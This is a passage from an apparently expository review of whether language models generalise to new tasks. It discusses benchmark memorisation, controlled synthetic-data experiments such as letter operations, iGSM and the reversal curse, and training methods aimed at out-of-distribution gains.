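The two faults push scores in opposite directions, but they do not simply cancel out. Suppose a test requires a function to have the name the project's programmers chose, but the task description doesn't mention that name. A model that works out a correct repair by itself will probably choose another name and fail, while a model that remembers the original repair will use the right name and pass. If this happened on all 82 tasks, a model that never relied on memory could score no more than about 84%. Any further gains would have to come from recall, so the benchmark increasingly rewards having seen the answers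 as scores approach the top.

ARC-AGI avoids some of these problems because its scored tasks are private and a game program decides objectively whether a player has won. But developers can still learn a great deal about the kind of task, even though the particular tasks are hidden.

### Better at new tasks, or more used to them?

One reading of the rising scores is that models have become able to handle new tasks. The other is that each format is new only at first. Once it is public, developers can generate practice tasks like those in the benchmark, and later models find the format familiar. The two readings make different predictions:

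| | If models handle new tasks | If each format becomes familiar |
|---|---|---|
| First score on an unannounced format | High for models that do well on older formats of similar difficulty | Low, even for models that do well on older formats |
| Scores after release | Rise as models improve on all kinds of new task | Rise fastest on that format |
| Scores on a similar test that is still private | Improve about as much | Improve much less |

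First scores on new benchmarks seem to support the familiarity explanation. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. However, the games may simply be harder, and the harness did not keep Sol's earlier reasoning, so much of this drop may have nothing to do with novelty. The format was also partly public before ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. The foundation had released three of the games for a competition in the summer of 2025, yet every leading model scored below 1% at launch. Publishing a few examples is evidently not enough to make a format familiar, so the familiarity explanation requires developers to have trained models for it, deliberately or not.

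There is some evidence that this happened with the older grids. In one of its reasoning chains, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta. These are the usual ARC colours, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or give the colours. The foundation takes this as a strong sign that the training data contained many ARC tasks. The colours show that Gemini had seen ARC tasks, but not how many points it gained from them. The foundation also explains how a developer could produce more tasks. A model writes and solves new tasks, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the correct ones and repeats the process, potentially for millions of tasks.

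Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, while the Fable models scored about 20%. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

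Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated case, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Both explanations predict some improvement on Witness, but the size of the gap suggests that part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 was specific to its format. The two benchmarks use different scoring scales, so the improvements are hard to compare exactly, and Anthropic has not said what it trained the model on.

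Astra's results are the best evidence for the first reading. The designers deliberately made the semi-private games different from the public ones, so unless the games had leaked, Astra could not have completed them by recalling solutions. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more trial and error than people even when they won, and now says this expectation was wrong for frontier models.

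The action count measures only the experience a player gathers within a game, whereas Chollet's definition also takes account of what the player learned beforehand. If Astra had practised on a hundred thousand similar games, it would need few actions in a new one, but its total experience would be enormous. Human testers also bring experience, including of video games, though presumably much less. Without knowing what Astra was trained on, nobody can say whether it learned these games efficiently in Chollet's sense or already knew most of what they require.

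Evidence from outside ARC-AGI is thinner. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff, but this is a single success and the game is a sequel to a well-known one. In October 2026, Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reported that Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight when Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, increased the share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks in its index. The more expensive American models did better under the new method. The Chinese models may have fallen because they had adapted to the public tasks, or because the new tasks were harder, which would lower weaker models' scores more.

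The two readings can both be partly right. Playing an unseen game well after practising on similar ones is a form of generalisation, and much broader than repeating an answer to a riddle. But it doesn't show how the same model would do on a task unlike any it had practised. To find out, a researcher could write a private set of tasks in a format that nobody has described in public, let each model keep its reasoning between steps, and test older and newer models on it at the same time. If Astra's large lead over Sol on ARC-AGI-3 appeared there too, that would support the first reading. The test would work only once for any group of models, because developers could train for the format after it was published.

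## Experiments on models whose training data is fully known

Researchers who train a model only on synthetic data know exactly what it was trained on. They can leave out one combination of steps, or every problem above a certain length, and use a program to check that the training data contains no such examples. A private benchmark keeps its tasks away from developers, but it doesn't show what a model was trained on.

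Fine-tuning an existing model on synthetic data takes less compute than training one from scratch. It gives weaker control, because the model's earlier training may have taught it useful skills.

### Two operations on four letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models on short strings of letters. An operation labelled F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the labels F1 and F2, the model should proceed as follows:

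1. It applies F1 and writes NCCY, followed by the remaining label, F2.
2. It applies F2 and gives the answer, CCYN.

The table shows how often models trained from scratch got both the written step and the answer right.

| Test condition | Operations in training | Operations in the test | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same operations | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| New combination | F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
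| One unseen operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Only unseen operations | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. But the last two rows are poor evidence for this. If F2 never occurs in training, no learner could work out what its label means. Another test has a similar problem, because its training strings used only the letters A to M and its test strings only N to Z. These letters are arbitrary symbols to the model, so it has no basis for predicting that F1 turns N into A unless it has seen F1 applied to N.

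The new combination is a fairer test because the training data included F2 in both positions. The models always got the first step right and almost always got the last one wrong. But F1 had followed F2 every time in training, so a model that applied F1 after every F2, whatever the label, would have made no mistakes on the training data, which is another case of two rules fitting the same data.

The 0.01% of answers that were correct also fits this explanation. F1 and F2 both turn ANAN into NANA, so a model that uses the wrong operation still gets such strings right. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the few correct answers to coincidences of this kind.

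Models trained only on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 always gave the correct answer, but after an incorrect step. They applied the operations in the order used in training, and the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When the researchers added an operation that reverses the string, so that order could matter, accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0% to 9.2%.

The result shows that training on a few combinations of two operations doesn't teach a model to treat each label as a separate instruction. A richer set of examples might do so. The pretrained model that Liang and colleagues fine-tuned on chains of five operations did far better on new chains, though it also had the benefit of its earlier training.

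### New lengths, noise and a little fine-tuning

Models trained only on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given five letters, a model might answer with four. Grouping the training text and cutting it into segments helped, probably because the model was then trained on a range of lengths. Padding every training input to a fixed length did not help.

Zhao and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the test inputs. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of altered symbols rose, and insertions lowered it the most. Zhao and colleagues class these edits as a change of format, but deleting a symbol also shortens the input, so part of the drop in accuracy may again be due to the change in length.

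Fine-tuning quickly repaired the models' failures on new operations once examples of the new kind made up about 0.015% of the data. If that is a share of all 456,976 four-letter strings, it is about 70 examples. Zhao and colleagues see this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But a model can't learn the answers for every string by memorising 70 examples. It must have learned a rule from them, which is a form of generalisation, even if it needed a few examples first. Fine-tuning helped less with unfamiliar strings of letters, and only when the new examples were close to the test strings.

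The paper also gives a theoretical bound on test error, similar to that of Ben-David and colleagues, but it measures the distance between the training and test distributions by total variation. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever no test input could have occurred in training. A three-letter string and an unknown operation are then equally distant from the training data, so the bound cannot predict which will be harder. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that the error must rise.

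### Whether the models were too small

Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to show anything about reasoning models. He also argues that the letter task is computation rather than reasoning, which he thinks involves choosing between approaches and abandoning a bad one. The task allows neither. Finally, the study has no human comparison, although people also do worse outside their field.

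The size objection has a partial answer. Zhao and colleagues report similar results for models trained from scratch with up to 3 billion parameters, and they fine-tuned two larger pretrained models:

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same operations | 100% | 100% |
| New combination | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
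| 5% of symbols altered | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| 30% of symbols altered | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Size alone does not seem to solve the problem. But the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, about three million examples of one narrow task in a fixed format. Such training can make a capable model rigid, so the results in the table may reflect the narrow fine-tuning more than what the models could do before it. A useful control would be to explain the two operations to the original Qwen3-14B in plain English and ask it to apply F2 twice. Goedecke's point about changing course also still applies, because none of these models had reinforcement learning on the task or any incentive to check its work.

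### School problems built from a graph

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported a much more encouraging result on a richer synthetic task. It used a generator called iGSM, which produces word problems in the style of GSM8K. The generator first builds a hierarchy, such as habitats that contain animals that have organs, and then a dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities calculated from it. It turns the relations into sentences, shuffles them and adds a question.

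In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

1. A manatee has 18 ilea.
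2. A marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees.
3. A manatee has 21 salivary glands.
4. A manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which leaves 16.
5. A marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which leaves 14.

The walruses are irrelevant. The problem doesn't define "organs", so the model has to learn from other problems that ilea and salivary glands are both organs. This problem takes five operations. Problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion distinct solution patterns, far too many for a small model to store. The researchers also kept the patterns used in training separate from those used in tests.

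Researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch. A 12-layer model trained only on problems of up to 21 operations solved 96.0% of those with 28 operations and 84.3% of those with 32. A solution counted as correct only if every step passed a check. The number of layers mattered a great deal. At 32 operations, a 20-layer model scored 87.4%, while a 4-layer model with roughly twice as many parameters scored 27.3%.

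Ye and colleagues conclude that the models learned a reasoning skill rather than memorising patterns. The letter experiments gave a contrasting result, although they also used small models and a fixed format. Zhao and colleagues trained on one length or a few combinations, whereas iGSM supplied every length up to the limit and a nearly endless variety of graphs. This difference in variety is the most obvious explanation, though differences between the tasks may also matter.

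### Correct answers from invalid steps

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with problems of up to 15 operations and scored answers and written steps separately. Their checker rejects a solution if it is unreadable, uses a quantity it has not defined, contains an arithmetic mistake or calculates something from the wrong inputs. The last column of the table comes from their counts.

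| Operations | Answer and steps correct, Ye and colleagues | Answer and steps correct, rerun | Answer correct, rerun | Correct answers with invalid steps | Invalid solutions that still end correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 0.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 91.8% | 77.0% | 83.3% | 7.5% | 32% |
| 21 | 87.9% | 68.1% | 77.8% | 12.5% | 33% |
| 22 | 84.0% | 53.2% | 67.8% | 21.4% | 34% |
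| 23 | 76.8% | 39.7% | 58.0% | 31.6% | 32% |

In the rerun, the models again solved problems longer than any in training, but less reliably than Ye and colleagues reported. At 23 operations, accuracy was 37 points lower than the reported figure. Two runs of the same recipe differed by about ten points in answer accuracy, and doubling the training made little difference.

Much of the attention will go to the rise from 0.5% to 31.6%. It does not mean that invalid steps became better at producing right answers. From 20 operations onwards, about a third of invalid solutions ended correctly at every length. What changed was how many solutions were invalid: 1% at 15 operations and 58% at 23. If i is the share of solutions with invalid steps, s the share of those that end correctly, and r the share of valid ones that do, then the share of correct answers that rest on invalid steps is

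$$\frac{i\,s}{i\,s + (1-i)\,r}.$$

With s and r fixed, this share grows as mistakes become more common. (r is slightly below 1 because the checker doesn't test whether a step should add or subtract.)

Some invalid steps are also less serious than others. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid steps. In 352, the checker could not read the solution. In 234, a step used the wrong quantity but got the right value, for example because the number of manatees in a marsh equals the number of glands in a manatee. In another 119, a wrong value disappeared when a later step multiplied it by zero. Such coincidences are more likely with remainders after division by 23 than with ordinary numbers. Still, more than half of the invalid solutions were readable and arithmetically correct, so the mistake would show only when the solution was compared with the problem.

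### Training on bad steps

Puduppully and colleagues then damaged the training solutions. They scrambled the words of the opening sentences in some solutions and, in others, replaced all the steps with those of an unrelated problem. The table shows answer accuracy. A model that always answers 0 would score about 15%.

| Steps in the training solutions | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
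| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The models that wrote unrelated steps scored 81.7%, which is lower than the models that wrote no steps (last row), so the unrelated steps contributed nothing. Most of the problems in that column are short enough to solve without writing anything down. No solution from the models with scrambled solutions passed the checker, yet with 30% of sentences scrambled they still did far better at 15 operations than models without steps. The scrambled text kept the names and values, and the rest of the solution was intact, which may have been enough to carry useful information forward.

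*Shape of Thought* (2025) found something similar in pretrained models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Training on solutions from a stronger model improved their reasoning even when every solution ended in a wrong answer, and sometimes helped more than training on human-written solutions. One proposed reason is that model-written text is closer than human-written text to what the smaller model would write. A solution with a wrong final answer can also contain many correct steps.

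Researchers also disagree about whether the iGSM models plan ahead. The models rarely calculate unnecessary quantities, which Ye and colleagues interpret as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training solutions contained no unnecessary steps either. When they trained models on solutions that calculated every quantity, only 40% of the models' solutions at 15 operations had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% when the training solutions had none.

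They also note that the standard question is always about the last quantity in the graph, so a model that simply works towards the end will seem to select what it needs. When they asked about a different quantity in 20-operation problems, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant sentences. This weakens the case for planning but doesn't refute it, since most solutions still had no unnecessary steps. Ye and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could usually identify the necessary quantities from the model's internal state before the model wrote the first step, even after a change of question.

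### Facts learned in one direction

Earlier experiments with controlled data found failures that people still cite as general limits of language models. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". In the test, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 invented names and descriptions of celebrities, and the researchers paired them at random so that no earlier training text could contain the facts. They fine-tuned a model on sentences such as one saying that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. When they gave the model the description and asked for the name, it was no more likely to produce the correct name than random words.

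Next-token prediction may explain the reversal curse. Training on a sentence that gives a name and then a film makes the film more probable after the name, but nothing in the training objective requires the name to become more probable after the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one reversal task, Llama, which learns from left to right, scored 0%, while GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

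Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, used every training text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that more data alone won't remove the problem, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one direction.

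The reversal curse is therefore best seen as a weakness of ordinary left-to-right training that other methods can reduce. It affects facts that a model must recall from training, and the task is much easier when the sentence stating the fact is in the prompt. These results all date from 2023 and 2024, and they do not show how often current models fail on rare facts.

### Long multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues argued in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of calculations from their training data. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a very large set of multiplications, it became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in that set but failed on larger ones, even when the training included written steps.

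The finding about larger numbers agrees with the letter experiments and with the later failures of commercial models on long puzzles. Transformers can learn to multiply, however. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber trained GPT-2 Small to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out the steps. They began with fully written solutions and gradually removed the steps. They trained the model on numbers of that size, so the result does not show whether it could multiply longer ones.

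### Training far past memorisation

Grokking is when a model fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new examples, then starts to generalise after much more training. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used it to study reasoning without written steps, in which a model must combine facts stored in its parameters. After very long training, their models could do this for two kinds of question, but for only one kind when the facts were out-of-distribution.

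A comparison question might ask whether Anna is older than Ben, and a composition question might ask for the capital of the country where Anna was born. The out-of-distribution questions used facts that the models had learned individually but never had to combine with others. The models answered the comparison questions correctly but failed on the composition questions.

The proposed explanation depends on where the network stores facts. A transformer passes information through a series of layers, each with its own parameters. The lower layers can look up two ages at the same time, and the upper layers can then compare them. The comparison also works for a newly learned age because it is stored in the lower layers like all the others.

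Composing two facts requires two lookups in sequence. The lower layers find that Anna was born in Peru, and the upper layers must then find the capital of Peru. If the model has learned that capital only as a separate fact, the fact is stored in the lower layers. By the time "Peru" is available, the calculation has already passed those layers. The model would need a second copy of the fact higher up, and nothing in training favoured storing one there.

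This explanation suggests letting layers share parameters, so that a fact learned once is available at both stages. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) notes that such models can answer unseen compositions correctly after long training, but finds that long training may add less than this suggests. On familiar data, the models followed the same reasoning path before and after grokking. A model could also generalise without the expected internal mechanism, or acquire the mechanism without grokking.

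Writing out the steps is a simpler way to avoid the problem. Once a model has written "Peru", it can start again from the lowest layer and look up the capital. Wang and colleagues' negative result therefore applies mainly to answers without a chain of thought. They also found that a fully grokked transformer was almost perfect on a difficult reasoning task with many possible paths, while GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed badly, even when they could retrieve the facts.

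### How many training tasks are enough

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), by Raventós and colleagues, examined how many different tasks a model must be trained on before it can learn a new task this way. Each task was a hidden list of weights w, and each prompt contained inputs x with outputs y = w · x plus noise. The transformer had to predict the output for another input.

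A model that has practised M tasks can follow either of two strategies. It can work out which of the practised tasks fits the examples best. The optimal version of this is a weighted average of the practised weights,

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},$$

where E_i is the total squared error of task i on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it can estimate w from the examples alone, using a standard method called ridge regression. With one weight, and a typical size of 1 for the weights, this estimate is

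$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the practised weights were 1 and 3, and a new task has weight 5, so the correct output for an input of 3 is 15. The prompt gives the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10), and σ² is 0.25. Weights 1 and 3 have total squared errors of 80 and 20 on these examples, so the first strategy settles on 3 and predicts 9. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 25/5.25, or about 4.8, and predicts 14.3.

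When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the first strategy and could not solve new tasks, but it could when trained on many more. For the smaller transformers in the study, the change came at about 2^11.5 (roughly 2,900) tasks. Above that number, they learned much as they would have from an unlimited supply of tasks. Training four times as long made little difference to this pattern, so a lack of time to memorise the tasks does not explain it.

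This is surprising because the first strategy always gives the lowest training loss on a finite set of practised tasks. The transformer still learned the more general method. So if training data is varied enough, a model can learn the more general rule even when the data does not settle which rule is right, or is slightly misleading.

The new tasks were still fairly similar to the training tasks, however, with the same form and with weights drawn from the same broad distribution. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) restricted training to one region of the possible weights instead of limiting the number of tasks. They found a similar transition, in which the model also handled weights outside the region once the region was wide enough. Meta-learning deliberately trains a model on many tasks so that it learns new ones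 quickly.

### Adding longer numbers

Addition is another task where a change to training turned failure into success. A transformer writes its answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so in 999 + 1 the first digit of the answer depends on every digit of the input. If the model writes the answer backwards, each digit depends only on two input digits and one carry, and the same small step works at any length.

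To add two numbers, the model also has to find the digits that have the same place value. Transformers receive information about the position of each symbol, usually counted from the start of the text. If a model is trained only on short sums, its training data doesn't include the later positions, and the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave digits with the same place value the same position. In 653 + 49 = 702, for example, the 3, the 9 and the 2 share a position. Models trained on numbers of up to 30 digits could then add numbers of up to 200 digits.

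The researchers had to build the structure of addition into the positions, so the model did not discover it. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as a sign that strong generalisation in arithmetic depends on such help. The work also shows that a model can fail on longer numbers because of how it represents its input, even if it has learned the steps.

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues used suitable number formats and position encodings to train models that could add numbers two and a half times as long as those in training. But accuracy on the longer numbers varied greatly with the random starting parameters and the order of the training data, even between models with the same design and the same score on familiar lengths.

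### What carries over to frontier models

The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to frontier models, which are thousands of times larger than most of the models tested, have seen far more varied data, and have usually had reinforcement learning, which allows them to check and revise their work. The 0.01% result on a new combination of two letter operations is little evidence of how a model that has read many descriptions of ciphers would perform. No one can convert the threshold of 2,900 regression tasks into a number for language either, because it isn't clear what would count as a separate task.

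Explanations that depend on the architecture or the training objective are more likely to apply to commercial models, because most of these still learn largely from left-to-right prediction and process text through a fixed series of layers. They should therefore have more difficulty recalling a rare fact in the less common direction, or combining two such facts without writing out intermediate steps. Measuring how much more difficulty they have would require tests on those models, especially with thinking mode off.

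Puduppully and colleagues warn against extending their results directly to frontier systems, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any model. As invalid solutions become more common on unfamiliar problems, a correct answer becomes weaker evidence that the steps were valid, unless invalid steps almost never lead to correct answers. The effect could be much smaller on ordinary mathematics problems than in iGSM, because invalid steps rarely produce the correct answer by chance on ordinary problems.

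Models with published training data, such as Olmo 3, could help researchers test whether the findings of these experiments apply to commercial systems. A researcher could search the data for familiar steps that never occur together, then test the model on combinations of those steps. The search would be difficult because the same combination can be worded in many ways, but the model would have learned from ordinary text rather than from a few million strings of letters.

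## Training methods meant to improve performance on new tasks

The experiments on small models suggest that more varied training can teach a model a more general rule. Researchers have tried to get the same effect in larger models by changing the training tasks and the rewards.

### The standard for a claimed gain

A training method improves generalisation only if it raises accuracy on families of tasks that the added training left out, and raises it more than the same amount of ordinary training would. The comparison is needed because any fine-tuning can raise a score by teaching the model to finish its answers or put them in the expected format. Suppose a model's score on logic puzzles rises from 60% to 66% after training on a new kind of mathematics data. If a copy trained for just as long on ordinary worked solutions scores 65%, only one of the six points is due to the new data.

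The untrained model with a good prompt is a useful second baseline. If a few worked examples in the prompt do as well as the training, the training has added little.

Deciding whether tasks belong to separate families is partly a matter of judgement. Much of the published evidence falls between clear cases such as changing the numbers in a problem, which stays within a family, and moving from arithmetic to detective stories, which does not. Researchers also usually cannot rule out that the test tasks appeared in the pretraining data, so "left out" normally means only that the tasks were absent from the training the researchers added.

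### From generated variants to symbolic logic

The most direct method is to generate many variants of each training problem, with new names and numbers, so that the model has to learn what they have in common. *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common strategy that needs a large amount of synthetic data to work well. The variants also cover only the changes their designers thought of. For example, Llama 3.1 8B still did badly on the problem with both Alice and Bob after Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned it on the original.

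Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, used test tasks that differed much more from the training tasks. They trained models on puzzles made of symbols and tested them on questions in ordinary language.

| Kind of reasoning | Training task |
|---|---|
| Deduction | Find truth values that make every formula in a list true |
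| Induction | Continue a sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110 (the next number is 106) |
| Abduction | Work backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true |

Two larger "teacher" models wrote about 142,000 solutions to some 16,500 such puzzles, and the researchers used these solutions to train two "student" models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The five tests included solving detective puzzles, identifying the most likely explanation of an event, and judging whether claims from Twitter and Wikipedia were true.

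The paper's headline gain of up to 14.60 points comes from one version of the Llama student on one test, WinoWhy, where its score rose from 48.6% to 63.2%. There were 64 versions, covering every combination of two students, two teachers, four mixtures of data and four ways of updating the model. Averaged over the five tests, the best Llama version gained 3.8 points and the best Qwen version gained 2.6. Only 30 of the 64 versions had a higher average than the student they started from. Each student's best version was also picked from 32 results, so its gain should be smaller if measured again.

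Cao and colleagues conclude that training on deduction transfers best, which was true when Llama was the teacher. When Qwen was the teacher, training on deduction lowered the Llama student's average in all four versions, and that student's best average came from training on abduction.

What the students learned is also unclear. The researchers did not check whether the teachers' solutions were correct, and the Llama teacher solved only 33% of the deduction test problems and 16% of the abduction ones. Many of the training solutions were therefore probably wrong, yet three of the four Llama students trained on its deductions improved. They may have learned to work through premises in order, which even a wrong solution can demonstrate. A control group trained on as many ordinary solutions from the same teacher would help settle this, but the study has none. It therefore meets the standard for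 distance from the training data but not for the baseline.

### Solving with symbols before numbers

AbstRaL, a method from Gao and colleagues, teaches a model to solve a word problem without its numbers. An example problem is to find Jung's age, given that Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older.

1. A language model replaces the numbers with symbols, so that Li is in0 years old and Jung is in1 years older.
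2. The trained model splits the question into smaller ones and answers them in symbols, which gives out0 = in0 + in1.
3. A script extracts the equation from the text.
4. An equation solver puts the numbers back and returns 14.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates GSM8K solutions rewritten in this form. Reinforcement learning follows, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for equations that resemble the correct ones. If A is the correct sequence of symbols and Ã the model's, the second reward is

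$$r_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}(\tilde{A}, A)}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}\right).$$

The edit distance is the number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. In the example, the answer out0 = in0 − in1 has one wrong symbol out of five and scores 80% of the maximum, so the model can learn from an answer that is nearly right.

The table compares AbstRaL with two baselines for the smallest and the strongest model in the study. The first two columns use the 100 GSM8K problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on, and their variants. The other columns use GSM-Plus, which alters all 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

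| Model and method | Originals | Variants | Changed numbers | Irrelevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, eight worked examples in the prompt | 38.0% | 34.0% | 34.8% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions | 35.0% | 32.3% | 30.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AbstRaL | 44.0% | 44.6% | 46.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, eight worked examples in the prompt | 95.0% | 87.7% | 84.1% | 76.3% |
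| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions | 96.0% | 88.1% | 86.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AbstRaL | 91.0% | 90.2% | 89.1% | 82.3% |

The small model improved everywhere. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between original and variant problems shrank from 7.3 points with prompting to 0.8, but 4 points of that 6.5-point drop came from a lower score on the originals. Gao and colleagues suggest that the method reduces overfitting to problems the model had already seen. But it may just introduce a few mistakes on problems the model could solve before. On the full GSM8K test set, which is less subject to chance, the model's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.2%.

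The first step could have given AbstRaL an unfair advantage, because a 70-billion-parameter model picked out the relevant numbers. But when the trained 7-billion-parameter model did every step itself, its score on problems with irrelevant conditions fell only from 82.3% to 81.8%. Removing reinforcement learning had a larger effect, lowering accuracy on the variants from 90.2% to 78.5%.

The training problems come from GSM8K, and all these test problems come from its test set or are variants of problems in it, so the results cannot show transfer to new families of problems. Gao and colleagues also tested the models on other mathematics and on general reasoning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the half-billion-parameter model improved from 30.0% to 34.7%, while the larger model gained less than half a point. The larger model also solved one more of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME.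 On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks that are mostly not mathematical, the larger model rose from 43.7% to 54.8%, while the version trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions reached 46.0%. This is a large gain over a reasonable baseline on tasks unlike the training problems, but it is exceptional, since the same model's scores on the four parts of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by less than a point.

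### General patterns before specific problems

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, separate the general method from the calculation in a different way. A teacher model describes how to solve each problem using only variable names, and the student learns from these descriptions. Reinforcement learning then trains the student on complete solutions that include numbers.

The reward in the second stage also depends on how confident the model was in its calculations. For each number that the model calculated, one can measure the entropy H of its prediction, which is 0 if it was certain and larger if it spread its probability over several tokens. Wang and Zhang take the largest value in the solution, H_max, and add to the usual reward

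$$+0.1\,e^{-H_{\max}} \text{ if the answer is right}, \qquad -0.3\,e^{-H_{\max}} \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

If the model was split evenly between two tokens on its least certain number, H_max is ln 2 and the factor is 0.5. A right answer then adds 0.05, and a wrong one subtracts 0.15, compared with 0.3 for a wrong answer given with full confidence.

They compared this with the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning on full solutions and then reinforcement learning. On five test sets that they describe as out-of-distribution, their method averaged 81.41% and the standard one 77.55%. The table gives the breakdown, averaged over four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

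| Test set | Contents | A few examples in the prompt, no training | Standard training | Patterns first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsDiv | Elementary word problems | 88.7% | 86.8% | 90.7% |
| SVAMP | Simple word problems, reworded | 90.2% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| MAWPS | Elementary word problems | 96.8% | 92.9% | 96.5% |
| TabMWP | Word problems with tables | 67.4% | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| GSM-Hard | GSM8K problems with larger numbers | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% |
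| Average | | 79.97% | 77.55% | 81.41% |

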